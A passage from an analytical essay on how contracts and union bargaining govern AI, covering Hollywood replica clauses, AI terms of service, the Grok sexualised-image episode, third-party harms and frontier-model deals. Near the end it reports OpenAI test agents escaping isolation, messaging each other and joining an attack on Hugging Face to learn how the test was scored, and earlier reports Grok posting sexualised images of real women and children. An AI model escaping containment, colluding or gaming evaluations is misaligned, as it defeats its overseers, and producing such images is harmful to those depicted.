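The clause also covers only Synthetics, not replicas of real actors. If the studio used Ruth's replica in the sequel without her consent, an arbitrator might order it to pay the fee it should have offered her. Breaking the agreement would then cost the studio no more than following it, apart from legal bills. A studio that expected even occasional violations to go unpunished would save money by never asking for consent.

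A studio caught replacing an actor illegally would also face bad publicity and have to negotiate with the same union again in a few years, neither of which the arithmetic counts. For a large studio, these consequences may well outweigh any award. They are less of a worry for a small production company that makes one film and closes.

An order to stop can also achieve more than a payment. The union's announcement about Politico mentions no payment, so the company may have kept whatever Report Builder earned during the case. But it lost all the product's future earnings, and it had earlier told Tani that customisable summaries were the feature subscribers requested most. Closing a product works well against a service that would otherwise run for years, but it is less useful to an actor whose replica has appeared in a film if most of the audience has already seen it.

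### When the agreement runs out

An actor can also lose access to arbitration when the union's agreement with producers terminates. In November 2023, the previous agreement had already terminated, and members were voting on the deal that ended the strike. SAG-AFTRA (2023) explained that if they rejected the deal, most of the previous agreement's terms would still apply, but the arbitration clause would not. The union could then arbitrate a claim that arose after the termination only if the producer had separately agreed to arbitration.

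The current film and television agreement runs until 30 June 2030. Suppose it expires then without a replacement or extension, and a studio misuses Ruth's replica. Her union could take the claim to arbitration if the misuse happened in May 2030. The same misuse in August might still break the rule, but the union would probably have to go to the NLRB or pressure the studio in some other way.

This could be a problem for the clause that stops studios from using replicas during a strike. The actors' last strike against the film studios began after their agreement had expired, and the next one probably would too. Unless the 2026 agreement specifically provides for arbitration during a strike, the clause could become harder to enforce when the union needs it.

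A longer agreement makes such gaps less frequent. These contracts usually last three years, and the studios proposed the fourth year for stability, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). A more direct solution would be to keep the arbitration clause in force for disputes about replicas after the rest of the agreement expires. The union's contract with Ethovox already keeps its dispute procedure in force after expiry.

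## Who has the power to bargain?

An arbitration clause only helps if the contract contains terms worth enforcing, and a union or a performer needs bargaining power to get them. Bargaining power depends mostly on what each side can do without a deal. Ruth Pell, the invented actor, has little on her own. If she turns down a day's work over a replica clause, she loses $1,246 and the studio calls another actor, which it couldn't do if every actor turned it down at once.

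Even a union that can stop production won't get everything it asks for. Suppose a clause would cost the studios $60 million over the life of a contract and a strike would cost them $500 million. (Both figures are invented.) The clause would cost 12 percent as much as the strike, so the studios gain by accepting it only if refusing would raise the chance of a strike by at least 12 percentage points. If the clause would cost only $1 million, a rise of 0.2 points would be enough.

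Employers need very little pressure to accept clauses that barely burden them, so an AI clause in a contract is weak evidence that the union was strong. A union can also get a more burdensome clause by making concessions, such as accepting smaller raises.

### The strikes of 2023

The actors' strike is the clearest case of workers winning AI terms by refusing to work. By early November, it had halted film and television production for about four months, according to TAG24's *SAG-AFTRA shoots down "final" offer from Hollywood studios amid major sticking point*. After the union rejected what the studios had called their final offer, the two sides resumed negotiations and reached a deal within days. In *Actors Reach Accord on AI*, the union's president said they argued about AI until the last of the strike's 118 days.

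The strike did not produce every replica term. In July the studios said they were already offering to get extras' consent and pay them again for any use of their replicas outside the original film. That offer came early in the dispute, so they probably gave up little by making it.

Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days. WGA (2023), a summary of the deal from the Writers Guild of America, reports that before the strike the companies had refused to engage on most issues and, on AI, had offered annual meetings about technology. The writers won firmer rules, under which studios must tell a writer if material they hand over contains AI output and cannot make writers use AI tools.

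Neither the writers nor the directors got payments for AI in 2023, as Axios pointed out when the actors reached their deal. This may have more to do with what each of the three unions had to sell than with how strong it was. A studio that wants to reuse an actor's face needs that actor, so the two sides can agree on a price. The writers, however, were mainly trying to stop studios from using AI in their place.

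The directors did not strike, yet their 2023 contract was the first in Hollywood to explicitly bar studios from assigning directors' creative work to generative AI, according to RedShark News' *No more strikes?*. Perhaps the studios wanted to settle with one union while another was on strike. They may also have had no plans to let AI direct a film, in which case they gave up nothing by agreeing.

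### The "Tilly tax"

In 2026 the actors' union wanted a levy on synthetic performers, which people in the industry called the "Tilly tax" after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. Producers would have had to pay as much into a fund for a synthetic performer as they would have paid a union member for the same role, so they would have saved nothing on wages.

The studios refused the levy. Their sources told TheWrap the reason was that synthetic performers were still hypothetical. That is a strange reason, because the levy would cost the studios nothing if they never used synthetic performers. They may have feared setting a precedent, since they have long resisted contract terms on technology they do not yet use. They may also have wanted to keep a cheap option open. Either way, the refusal suggests that they expected the levy to cost them something eventually.

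The union accepted the "significant additional value" test, with bargaining and arbitration over each use, rather than strike for a fixed levy on synthetic performers. The levy would have raised the price of every synthetic performer automatically, whereas under the test the union has to argue each case.

### The advertisers said yes

A year earlier, the union had won a version of the levy from the advertising industry. DLA Piper, the law firm that led the advertisers' negotiating team, sets out the terms in *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts MOAs transform in the digital age* (2025). If an advert has at least one human in a principal on-camera role and also uses a synthetic performer, the producer must pay one and a half session fees for the synthetic performer. The producer also owes pension and health contributions on those fees and on any use and holding fees a human would have earned.

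Suppose a session fee is $1,000. The producer owes one and a half times that, $1,500, for the synthetic performer, plus contributions of 19.95 percent if it bargains through the advertisers' joint committee. With those contributions, the total is $1,799.25 before any contributions on use fees. A human would have cost one session fee, so the human is cheaper on this part of the bill.

However, the contract sets no price for adverts that use only synthetic performers. The producer and the union must instead negotiate in good faith over the contribution, "if any", to the pension and health plans. An advertiser might therefore pay nothing for replacing both actors in an advert, despite owing a known penalty for replacing only one. SAG-AFTRA told members that the deal removes the economic advantages of synthetic performers, which is a fair description only of adverts that also use human actors.

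Advertisers had reason to accept what the studios refused. The union had struck against the film studios in 2023 and was on strike against video game companies during the talks, so advertisers had reason to take the threat of a strike seriously. In return, some of the rates for showing adverts on television stayed at their 2022 level, and advertisers can now use an advert for up to 24 months before they have to renegotiate. The union valued the whole deal at $218.4 million in new earnings and contributions over three years, and 96.9 percent of those who voted approved it.

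### Nearly a year without a game contract

The video game strike lasted much longer than the film strike, probably in part because games take years to make and much of the work needs no actors. A game company can keep working for months without them, while a film crew has to stop filming.

The union strengthened its bargaining position by signing separate agreements with companies that accepted its AI terms. After nine months, these agreements covered more than 195 games. They let actors earn some money during the strike, which made it easier to hold out, and they let competitors hire performers the struck companies could not. Most of the games seem to have been independent productions, though, so the large companies did not lose many performers to direct rivals.

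The contract that ended the video game performers' strike requires an employer to get a performer's written permission before making a digital replica, according to Value the Markets' *Video game performers approve contract to officially end nearly yearlong strike*. The companies' spokesperson called the contract's AI protections "industry-leading". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, hoped members would look back and think the sacrifices had been worth it. Many had gone nearly a year without much of their usual work, which is a lot to give up for terms that film actors already had.

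### What the fourth year cost

The studios' main goal in 2026 was to avoid a repeat of the 2023 strikes. They asked all the Hollywood unions for longer contracts, and SAG-AFTRA told members that it accepted a fourth year only after the employers made it worthwhile.

It is hard to say exactly what the studios paid for it. They raised their health and pension contributions by one percentage point each, the pension increase being part of a plan to merge the union's two pension funds. They also increased what actors earn when films and programmes move to streaming. The yearly raises were ordinary, and TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* lists them for both contracts.

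| | 2023 contract, after the strike | 2026 contract, without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly raises | 7%, 4%, 3.5% | 3% each year |
| Total with compounding | 15.2% over three years | 12.6% over four years |
| Votes in favour | 78.33% | 91.42% |
| Turnout | 38.15% | 19.25% |

The difference in raises doesn't reflect only the effect of striking, because prices had risen unusually fast before the 2023 deal. But the union did give up something valuable by agreeing to a fourth year. RedShark News points out that the union cannot call a strike over AI until 2030. If studios start using synthetic performers widely in 2028, the union can bargain over each one and go to arbitration, but it cannot stop production.

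The 2026 vote is weaker evidence of members' support than the 91.42 percent approval suggests. Turnout was 19.25 percent, so about 18 percent of eligible members voted yes. In 2023 about 30 percent did, even though that deal was more controversial. Many members may have seen no need to vote in 2026. Dalton (2026), in *Actors’ union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, says that ratification was widely expected and a walkout never seemed likely. Still, studios can't learn much from the result about how many actors would strike in 2030, because four-fifths of members didn't vote.

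The writers' 2026 contract shows how a strike can weaken a union in the next round of bargaining. Their health plan lost $122 million in 2023 and 2024, partly because the strike reduced their work and therefore contributions to the plan. The new contract brings the plan $321 million, including $280 million from the studios (TheWrap's *WGA Members Overwhelmingly Vote to Ratify New Studio Deal With 90.4% Approval*). The writers also accepted a four-year term, after the studios had asked for five years (Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers’ guild vote in favour of new contract*).

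The writers kept their 2023 AI protections and gained little beyond them. A company must notify the guild in writing if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system, and the guild can ask to discuss the licence, including any payment. RedShark News suggests that the writers gave up stronger AI terms in exchange for the health money. That is plausible, since a union can't easily threaten another strike when its members might lose their health cover.

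One advantage of the long contracts for the unions is that they expire within two months of each other. The writers' agreement ends on 1 May 2030 and the actors' film agreement on 30 June 2030. According to Ray (2026), in *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*, the actors' new television animation contracts also end on 30 June and promise enhanced AI protections and a 12.6 percent wage increase. If talks go badly that year, the studios could face strikes by writers, film actors and animation voice actors at the same time.

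### Refusing a scan alone and together

A union can win a consent clause that individual members have little power to use. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, concedes in *Artificial Intelligence and Consent* (2024) that a producer can refuse to hire someone who won't be scanned.

An actor can refuse a scan more safely if she is famous or the writers created the part for her, because the studio can't easily replace her. Most actors can refuse a scan only by turning down the job.

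British actors tried to gain bargaining power by threatening to refuse digital scans together. In December 2025 their union, Equity, asked 7,746 film and television performers whether they would refuse to be scanned on set to get AI protections. About 75 percent voted, and more than 99 percent of those said they would. A producer can replace one actor who refuses a scan but would struggle to replace most of the profession. According to Equity, 90 percent of British film and television uses its agreements, and over three-quarters of the performers working under them are union members (Screen Daily's *Equity AI ballot*).

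The vote only tested opinion, and under British law Equity would have needed a second, formal ballot before its members could take industrial action. Even so, Pact, the producers' association, improved its offer by the union's deadline, and Equity's general secretary, Paul Fleming, credited the members' determination (Morning Star's *Actors hopeful for AI protections*).

The American deal also helped. After SAG-AFTRA's members approved their contract in June 2026, Fleming called it a "clear global minimum standard", as the law firm Wiggin reports in *AI and the Creative Industries*. Some of the same streaming companies make programmes in both countries, and they will find it difficult to argue in London that they can't afford protections they have just accepted in Los Angeles.

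The British deal that followed in November would replace blanket consent with permission for each project. According to EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026), citing The Guardian, producers would also have to pay performers for using their replicas and limit access to the files, and could not use replicas during a strike where the use requires consent. Minimum fees for films with budgets above £50 million would rise by 24.1 percent over three years. Equity recommended the offer to its members, who had until 30 November to vote. If they accepted, the deal would run from January 2027 to the end of 2029.

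It is less clear how much the threat achieved on AI. Before the ballot result, Pact had already offered terms that it described as consistent with those in other countries. Fleming wanted protections that "build on, not merely replicate" the American ones. The ballot may have won better wording and more money, but the final terms look a lot like the American ones, and the deal contains no explicit protection against using performances to train AI, one of Equity's central demands.

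### Terms that cost the employer little

Pact also said that most productions don't scan their cast. If so, a rule on scanning would cost most producers nothing, and they could agree to it easily. The notices about AI training in the American actors' and writers' contracts are also easy to agree to, because sending a letter and attending a meeting cost little compared with paying performers or writers a share of each licence.

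| Agreement | Pressure on the employer | Gained on AI | Not gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US commercials, 2025 | No strike, but the union was striking elsewhere | Pay for some synthetic performers, and consent for training | A fixed payment for adverts without humans |
| US writers, 2026 | No strike | Notice of training licences | Guaranteed payment for training |
| US film and television actors, 2026 | No strike | A test for using synthetic performers | The levy |
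| UK film and television actors, 2026 | Non-binding ballot on refusing scans | Consent and pay for each project | Explicit protection from training |

Film and television companies on both sides of the Atlantic have made concessions to actors on digital replicas but not on AI training. They need living actors' cooperation to make most films, so a dispute about replicas can disrupt their business. Training uses performances they already own, and an actor's refusal to work doesn't stop the companies from licensing those.

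Advertisers did agree not to use performers' data for training without consent. Perhaps they gave up less by agreeing, since they make their money selling products like cars or shampoo and have no large film libraries to license to AI companies.

The terms most likely to have required real pressure are those that charge employers for something they wanted to do, such as the actors' pay for days worked by a replica and the payments for synthetic performers in adverts. The union failed to get another such term, a levy on synthetic performers in films.

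A clause that an employer accepts easily can still be valuable to a union later. When Politico signed its contract with the PEN Guild in 2024, it probably did not expect its promise of 60 days' notice and bargaining to be much of a burden. Two years later, that promise had helped the union shut down two AI products. Unions therefore have good reason to ask for AI terms early, because employers will resist less while they have no product to protect. However, the studios' refusal of the levy shows that some employers also recognize that early terms can matter later.

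### Workers without a union

Few American workers can make any of these threats. In 2024, 9.9 percent of US wage and salary workers belonged to a union, and only 5.9 percent of those in the private sector did, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Hollywood's unions, however, can stop most large productions at once. AI terms have spread to more than three dozen NewsGuild contracts, but those cover individual news organisations.

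Workers can organise, but their employer does not have to agree to anything, and AI can make it easier for the employer to withstand a strike. If a company can handle most of its customers' calls with AI, a strike by its call centre staff will do little damage. The staff would have had more power a few years earlier, before the technology worked, but they had less reason then to ask for protection from it.

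Actors are in a better position for the moment because audiences want to see particular people. That helps stars much more than extras, whom audiences don't recognise. A union contract lets extras use some of the stars' bargaining power, since a strike takes the stars off the set too.

### Consumers

An individual who objects to a chatbot's terms is in roughly Ruth's position, but without a union. If she refuses them, she loses the product and the supplier loses one customer out of millions. Her business is worth less to the supplier than it would pay a lawyer to discuss the clause with her.

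A user could try a competitor, but the terms there are probably similar. In Newman and Sawicki's survey of 86 AI tools, the terms for 84 percent limited the damages a user could recover. Someone who wanted to avoid that clause would have had about 14 tools to choose from, and would have had to read all 86 sets of terms to find them. Because hardly anyone does this, a supplier gains few customers by offering better terms.

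Large customers get better terms than individuals. OpenAI, for example, promises to cover the costs of copyright claims for some customers, but not for ordinary ChatGPT users. A company with thousands of paid accounts can move them all to a rival, so a provider has reason to make such a promise to keep that customer.

Ordinary users occasionally get a term changed by complaining in public, as researchers did when Midjourney threatened to pursue users who infringed copyright. This works best on terms that look bad in a headline, which a limit on damages rarely does. Users could also organise a boycott, but no equivalent of labour law would require the supplier to meet them or share information with them.

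### AI suppliers and the state

A supplier usually has more bargaining power than its customer when the contract uses the supplier's standard terms, but the US military had much more power than an ordinary customer. When Anthropic refused to drop its last two restrictions, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. The Pentagon could therefore refuse Anthropic's terms and still get a capable model.

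President Trump gave agencies that depended on Claude six months to phase it out, which suggests that some could not replace it immediately. Anthropic could also walk away, because it could do without an agreement worth up to $200 million. If neither side could have done more than walk away, they might have compromised or parted quietly.

But a government can also punish the other side for refusing its terms. A film studio that dislikes the actors' terms cannot order other companies to stop hiring actors. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic's business with Pentagon contractors and raised the possibility of forcing Anthropic to supply its model. Court rulings on those threats matter to future bargaining, even though they don't set contract terms, because fewer suppliers will refuse if officials are freer to punish them for it.

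Pressure can also come from public criticism, which led OpenAI to strengthen its contract's wording on surveillance. The Pentagon accepted the change, perhaps because it had never planned to use the model for intentional surveillance of Americans and so gave up little by agreeing.

AI suppliers could gain bargaining power by acting together, as workers do in a union. If every company with a suitable model refused to sell it for the mass surveillance of Americans, the Pentagon would have no rival to turn to. But competing companies that agree on the terms they will offer a customer risk an antitrust lawsuit, even though US antitrust law generally lets workers bargain together through a union. Each company can adopt the same restriction on its own, but each then has a reason to drop it, because the first to do so gets the contract.

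## What happens to people outside the contract?

Two well-matched companies can agree on a contract that suits them both and still harm people who had no say in it. In a hypothetical case, an AI developer licenses its image generator to a photo app without the filter that blocks nude pictures of real people. Each company gains $10,000 from leaving the filter out. The app's users then make nude pictures from photographs of strangers, causing those strangers a total of $30,000 in harm. The deal produces a net loss of $10,000, but the companies sign it because neither of them bears the $30,000 in harm.

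Economists call a loss like this an externality. It is one kind of third-party effect, which is a gain or loss that a contract causes for someone who did not agree to it.

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase argued that the people harmed could in principle bargain too. The strangers could offer the two companies $24,000 to keep the filter. Each company would then get $12,000 instead of $10,000, and the strangers would lose $24,000 instead of $30,000. If the law let the strangers forbid the deal, they would pay nothing, because the companies' $20,000 gain would not cover the strangers' $30,000 loss. The companies keep the filter in either case, and the law determines only who pays for it.

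Coase knew that bargaining is rarely free, and here it would cost too much. If 3,000 people each suffer $10 of harm, finding them and collecting their money would probably cost more than $10 per person, and each of them would do best by letting the others pay. When the companies sign, nobody knows which strangers the app's users will target, and some victims may not discover the pictures until years later. Paying one app to keep its filter would also encourage other apps to ask for money.

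### The pictures made with Grok

At the end of 2025, users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot with a public account there, to alter photographs of women and children to show them in bikinis or sexual poses. Grok, which was made by X's owner, xAI, posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. That is nearly half a million images a day, too many for anyone to have negotiated over one by one.

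In *The New York Times*, the three reporters estimated how many of the images were sexual, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research group, made its own estimate. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) includes a third count, from early in the episode.

| Who counted | What they examined | What they found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images, sorted by two AI models, with some checked by hand | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million of the total |
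| Center for Countering Digital Hate | A random sample of 20,000 images | About 65% were sexualised, or just over 3 million of the total, including more than 23,000 of children |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal attire, and 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger |

Different definitions explain much of the disagreement. The reporters counted only women, while the Center also counted men and children and treated any picture of a person in swimwear as sexual. That definition would include a picture Elon Musk shared of himself in a bikini. The Center did not look at the original photographs or the requests, or determine whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. So the three million probably include some pictures that harmed nobody.

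The figure for children is extrapolated from 101 images in the sample. With sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, which is appalling at either end. The 2 percent that AI Forensics found covers every image of a young-looking person, sexual or not, so the two figures aren't comparable.

xAI's own rules already forbade some of this. An earlier version of xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* banned depicting "likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner" and sexualising children. On 2 January, Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that Grok's images of minors in minimal clothing appeared to violate the policy. Pictures of adults in bikinis were less clearly forbidden, since a bikini is not necessarily pornographic. The company, now called SpaceXSI, has a newer policy that is more specific. SpaceXSI's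 *Acceptable Use Policy* bans "undressing or nudifying real persons".

A better-worded policy would have given the women in the pictures little more protection, because the company still decided whether to enforce it. According to TechSpot, X said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. That treats the user as the wrongdoer, although Grok made the pictures and posted them from its own account.

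Governments could act for people who had no contract to rely on. Conger and colleagues report that Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations, and TechSpot adds France, Australia and Brazil. Indonesia and Malaysia also announced blocks on Grok, according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*.

The British regulator, Ofcom, opened its case on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to protect people in Britain from illegal content. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to order advertisers and payment companies to withdraw from a site, or internet providers to block it. No private party in this episode had similar powers.

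But the regulators were slow. By mid-October, Ofcom was still gathering evidence and had not issued provisional findings (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). It had narrowed the case to illegal content after X fixed an unrelated fault that let some unverified accounts access pornography. Ofcom has also warned that the law limits what it can do about chatbots that are not part of a social network (Digital Watch, *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*).

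The European Union had not decided its case by early December. Its Digital Services Act makes large platforms assess the risks their services create, but X decided what to include in its own assessments. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as "low risk". An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect the same week her article appeared. She questions whether Europe needs another rule more than it needs to enforce the ones it has. Her criticism is fair, but it is about enforcing public law and gives no reason to think a private contract would have done better.

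### Tilly Norwood

The AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood comes from Particle6, a London studio not covered by the American actors' agreement. Pierrepont's *AI actor Tilly Norwood set for debut amid controversy* (2026) reports that the character is due to star in the studio's feature film *Misaligned*, a comedy-drama about an AI being with "no childhood" and "no lived experience". At the end of September, KYMA's *AI-generated actress on film debut and Hollywood backlash* (2026) still described the film as upcoming.

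The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, said in 2025 it opposed replacing human performers with synthetic ones (TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Refutes the Idea of ‘AI Actors’ Like Tilly Norwood*). It warned producers that have signed its agreement that they must give notice and bargain before using one. A signatory studio that cast Tilly Norwood today would also have to meet the 2026 agreement's test of "significant additional value". Particle6 can cast the character in its own film without meeting any test.

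The union cannot control such companies, which is partly why SAG-AFTRA warned members in 2023 that a complete ban on AI could have serious unintended consequences. It did not specify them, but one is that producers gain more by staying outside the agreement as it becomes stricter. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a synthetic performer would save any producer $50,000, but notice, bargaining and the risk of arbitration would cost a signatory $60,000. The signatory hires a human, while a producer outside the agreement saves $50,000 and can sell its film for less.

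Non-union actors are the most exposed to this because they look for work with producers that have not signed the agreement, where it does not protect them. If the agreement pushes the use of synthetic performers towards those producers, it could protect union members partly by shifting harm to actors who already have less protection. Nobody seems to have measured whether this is happening, and it may be too early to tell, since *Misaligned* was still unreleased at the end of September.

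When a producer saves an actor's fee by using a synthetic performer, the actor's loss is the producer's gain, and some of it may reach audiences as cheaper or more plentiful films. Society as a whole may be no poorer, even though the actor is worse off. In the Grok case, a woman whose photograph Grok altered lost her privacy and dignity, and nobody gained anything comparable. So the argument that private deals make society poorer is weaker for synthetic performers than for sexual images. Actors can reasonably reply that they still care who gets the money, and that this calculation leaves out anything the makers of the technology took from them without paying.

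Some people outside the actors' agreement may also gain from the AI actor Tilly Norwood. Its creator, Eline Van der Velden, told CBS News (*Tilly Norwood's creator insists the AI actor is creating Hollywood jobs*) that her small team had grown sixfold since she turned to AI and that her hires included actors. She has an interest in saying so, and one studio's growth does not show what happens to jobs across the industry.

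### Performers whose work trained a model

SAG-AFTRA says the program behind the AI character Tilly Norwood was trained on the work of countless performers without their permission and without payment. If so, those performers were not party to any of the contracts involved in making the character.

The actor Briony Monroe believes that Particle6 used her face in particular. STV News' *'I believe my face was used to create an AI actress'* reports that the company denies this and says it developed the character "entirely from scratch". The company and the union could both be right, because a general model may be trained on thousands of films without copying any one face. Monroe would then have no claim over her likeness, but her recordings, or other people's, could still have been used.

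Performers can hardly bargain over training when they don't know who used their work. Monroe's union, Equity, has announced a plan to organise tens of thousands of actors to send subject access requests, which are demands under data-protection law to see what personal data a company holds (Digital Watch's *UK actors’ union demands rights as AI uses performers’ likenesses without consent*). An actor needs no contract with the company to make a request, because the right comes from a statute. The answers could help Equity work out whom to negotiate with, although a studio that rents somebody else's model may not know what the developer trained it on.

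In 2023, none of the Hollywood guilds won a requirement of consent for AI training in their contracts with the film studios, as SAG-AFTRA acknowledged. The writers reserved the right to argue that their agreement or the law already prohibits training on their work. SAG-AFTRA said it had kept the same right, but its contract does not mention that right. Even if either union won that argument under its agreement, the result would bind only the signatories, not an AI company that had copied the films from the internet.

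AI tools' terms of service can also expose outsiders' work when users upload it. In Newman and Sawicki's survey of 86 tools, the overwhelming majority of the terms gave the provider a licence to whatever a user submitted, and the terms frequently required users to promise that they held the necessary rights. Suppose a podcaster uploads a recording of Ruth Pell, the invented actor, without asking her. The podcaster cannot give away Ruth's rights, but the provider may not discover that the promise was false until after it has used the recording. If Ruth sues the provider, the provider can often demand that the podcaster cover its losses. These clauses determine whether the provider or the podcaster pays, but they give Ruth no new rights.

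### Can a contract let an outsider sue?

The rule of privity normally stops an outsider from suing on a contract, but the parties can choose to let her. In the United States, she can sue as a third-party beneficiary if the parties intended the contract to benefit her, but not merely because she would have gained if they had kept their promises. England's Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets an outsider enforce a term if the contract says she may. She can also enforce a term that appears to benefit her, unless the contract shows that the parties did not intend her to be able to enforce it. The contract must identify her by name, class or description, but she need not exist when the parties sign it.

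A supplier could use this rule to help people nobody can name in advance. One sentence in an image generator's terms would be enough, such as "any real person whom a user depicts sexually without consent may enforce this clause". This would cover strangers and people who discover the pictures years later, two of the groups that Coase's bargaining leaves out.

Without such a sentence, a woman whom Grok depicted could argue that xAI banned pornographic likenesses for the benefit of people like her. The company could reply that the contract concerned only its relationship with its users. Its present terms, SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service*, are an agreement between the user and the company. Even if she won this argument, she could sue only the user for breaking the promise, not xAI, because the user made it. The user may be anonymous, live abroad or have no money.

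A pass-down clause requires a customer to impose the supplier's rules on its own customers. For example, the developer in the first example could license its image generator on condition that the photo app's operator bans nude pictures of real people. The operator could then close the account of a user who broke the ban, and the developer could cut off an operator that didn't enforce it. Similarly, under the actors' 2026 agreement, a studio that sells a replica can pass on its responsibility only if the buyer accepts the replica rules.

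Pass-down clauses extend a rule to companies and users the supplier never deals with, but do not by themselves let the person in the photograph enforce it. The user is accountable to the app company, which is accountable to the developer. If both companies would rather keep the user's subscription, nobody enforces the rule.

A supplier could require every app to adopt a clause that the people depicted can enforce. No major AI supplier appears to have done this. Newman and Sawicki's survey looked at terms on copyright, disputes and changes to the contract, so it does not show how many tools give outsiders any rights. Suppliers have a good commercial reason to avoid such a clause, because it would expose their customers to lawsuits that a competitor's customers would not face.

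People outside the contract have one advantage. A supplier's limit on damages or ban on class actions generally binds only people who accepted its terms, so an outsider can bring a claim under a statute without those restrictions. Some of the women in the Grok pictures may have lost this advantage, because they appeared to be ordinary X users and would have accepted X's terms. If those terms resemble the ones in Newman and Sawicki's survey, a woman with an account could be in a weaker position than one who had never joined.

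### When private rules help outsiders

Supporters of private rules can point out that a safeguard built into a product protects people who have never heard of it. On 14 January, xAI said it had blocked Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The block applied to every user on X, including paying users, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). No woman had to find the user, hire a lawyer or prove a breach to be covered by it. Software can also block a picture before anyone sees it, whereas a court usually acts afterwards.

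The company's motives make this weaker evidence for leaving the matter to contracts. It acted after a public outcry and after several governments had begun investigating, and its first restriction, on 8 January, left image generation available to paying users. After the later block, Grok still put women into leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and its separate app and website let users make sexual content in private, as Conger and colleagues found. Months later, *WIRED* found fully explicit videos made with the company's tools (IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*).

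Industry norms can also influence companies that a union agreement cannot bind. When Particle6 began looking for an agent for Tilly Norwood, the talent agency WME said it represents humans, and Gersh, another big agency, said it would not be the one to sign a synthetic client, according to Particle.news' *Actors’ Unions and Major Agencies Rebuke ‘AI Actress’ Tilly Norwood*. The actor Melissa Barrera had suggested that performers leave any agency that signed the character, and Natasha Lyonne wanted the guilds to boycott it. Agencies earn money from human clients, so they had reason to listen to performers. The agencies' stance made it harder for Particle6 to find the character work in Hollywood, but the studio responded by making its own film.

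Outsiders probably benefit most when a contract's clauses are copied elsewhere. California's law on replica contracts, which borrowed a phrase from the actors' 2023 agreement, protects performers who never joined the union, and the American terms gave British actors a benchmark. Journalists elsewhere can also cite the Politico ruling without having paid for the case. But because the union that fights a case bears the whole cost while other workers share the gain, unions will probably bring fewer test cases than would be worthwhile for workers as a whole.

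### Harms too large to pay for

Letting every injured outsider sue would still not be enough if the harm exceeded what the company could pay. Suppose a company worth $10 billion can earn $50 million from a deal that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, twenty times what the company would earn. But the company can lose only the $10 billion it has, so its own expected loss is $10 million. On average, it gains $40 million by signing the deal, so it signs.

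A promise in the contract to compensate everyone affected would not change this result, because the promise is worth no more than the company's assets. Compulsory insurance could partly help. If the company had to buy $100 billion of cover, a fair premium would be about $100 million, which would make the deal unprofitable. But the insurance would still pay for only a tenth of the damage, and an insurer might refuse to sell that much cover without past losses to judge the risk by.

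If a deal between two companies led to many deaths, no later payment could compensate the people who died. Protecting them would require someone to stop the deal beforehand, and neither company has a financial reason to give an outsider that power.

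## Can contracts govern how frontier AI is trained and released?

With frontier AI, a contract may come too late to stop something dangerous. A developer trains a model, tests it and often uses it internally before any customer signs a contract, and most of the contracts examined so far limit only what happens after signing.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, began during an OpenAI test. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws, and it had launched tens of thousands of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined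 the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored. California's SB 53 turned out not to cover the attack. OpenAI's use policy did not help either, because the company was running its own models and had no customer to hold to the policy.

A few contracts do reach back into training, testing or the decision to release.

### Microsoft and the AGI clause

The best known of these contracts is between OpenAI and Microsoft, which has invested in the company since 2019. For years, their deal included a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026) traces the clause's revisions in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

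| Version | How the companies would know that AGI had arrived | What depended on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | OpenAI's general definition, with no published test | Microsoft's licence, which covered "pre-AGI" technology |
| 2023, as later reported | OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profit for its earliest investors | Microsoft's rights to the technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI would declare it and an independent expert panel would verify it | Microsoft's exclusive rights, its access to research methods and its share of revenue |
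| April 2026 | The announcement does not mention AGI | Revenue payments run to 2030 whatever OpenAI's technology can do |

The clause divided up money and technology but never required anyone to stop training. The $100 billion profit test had almost nothing to do with danger. A very profitable system for selling adverts might have counted as AGI, but a model that could help someone design a pathogen would not have if it earned little.

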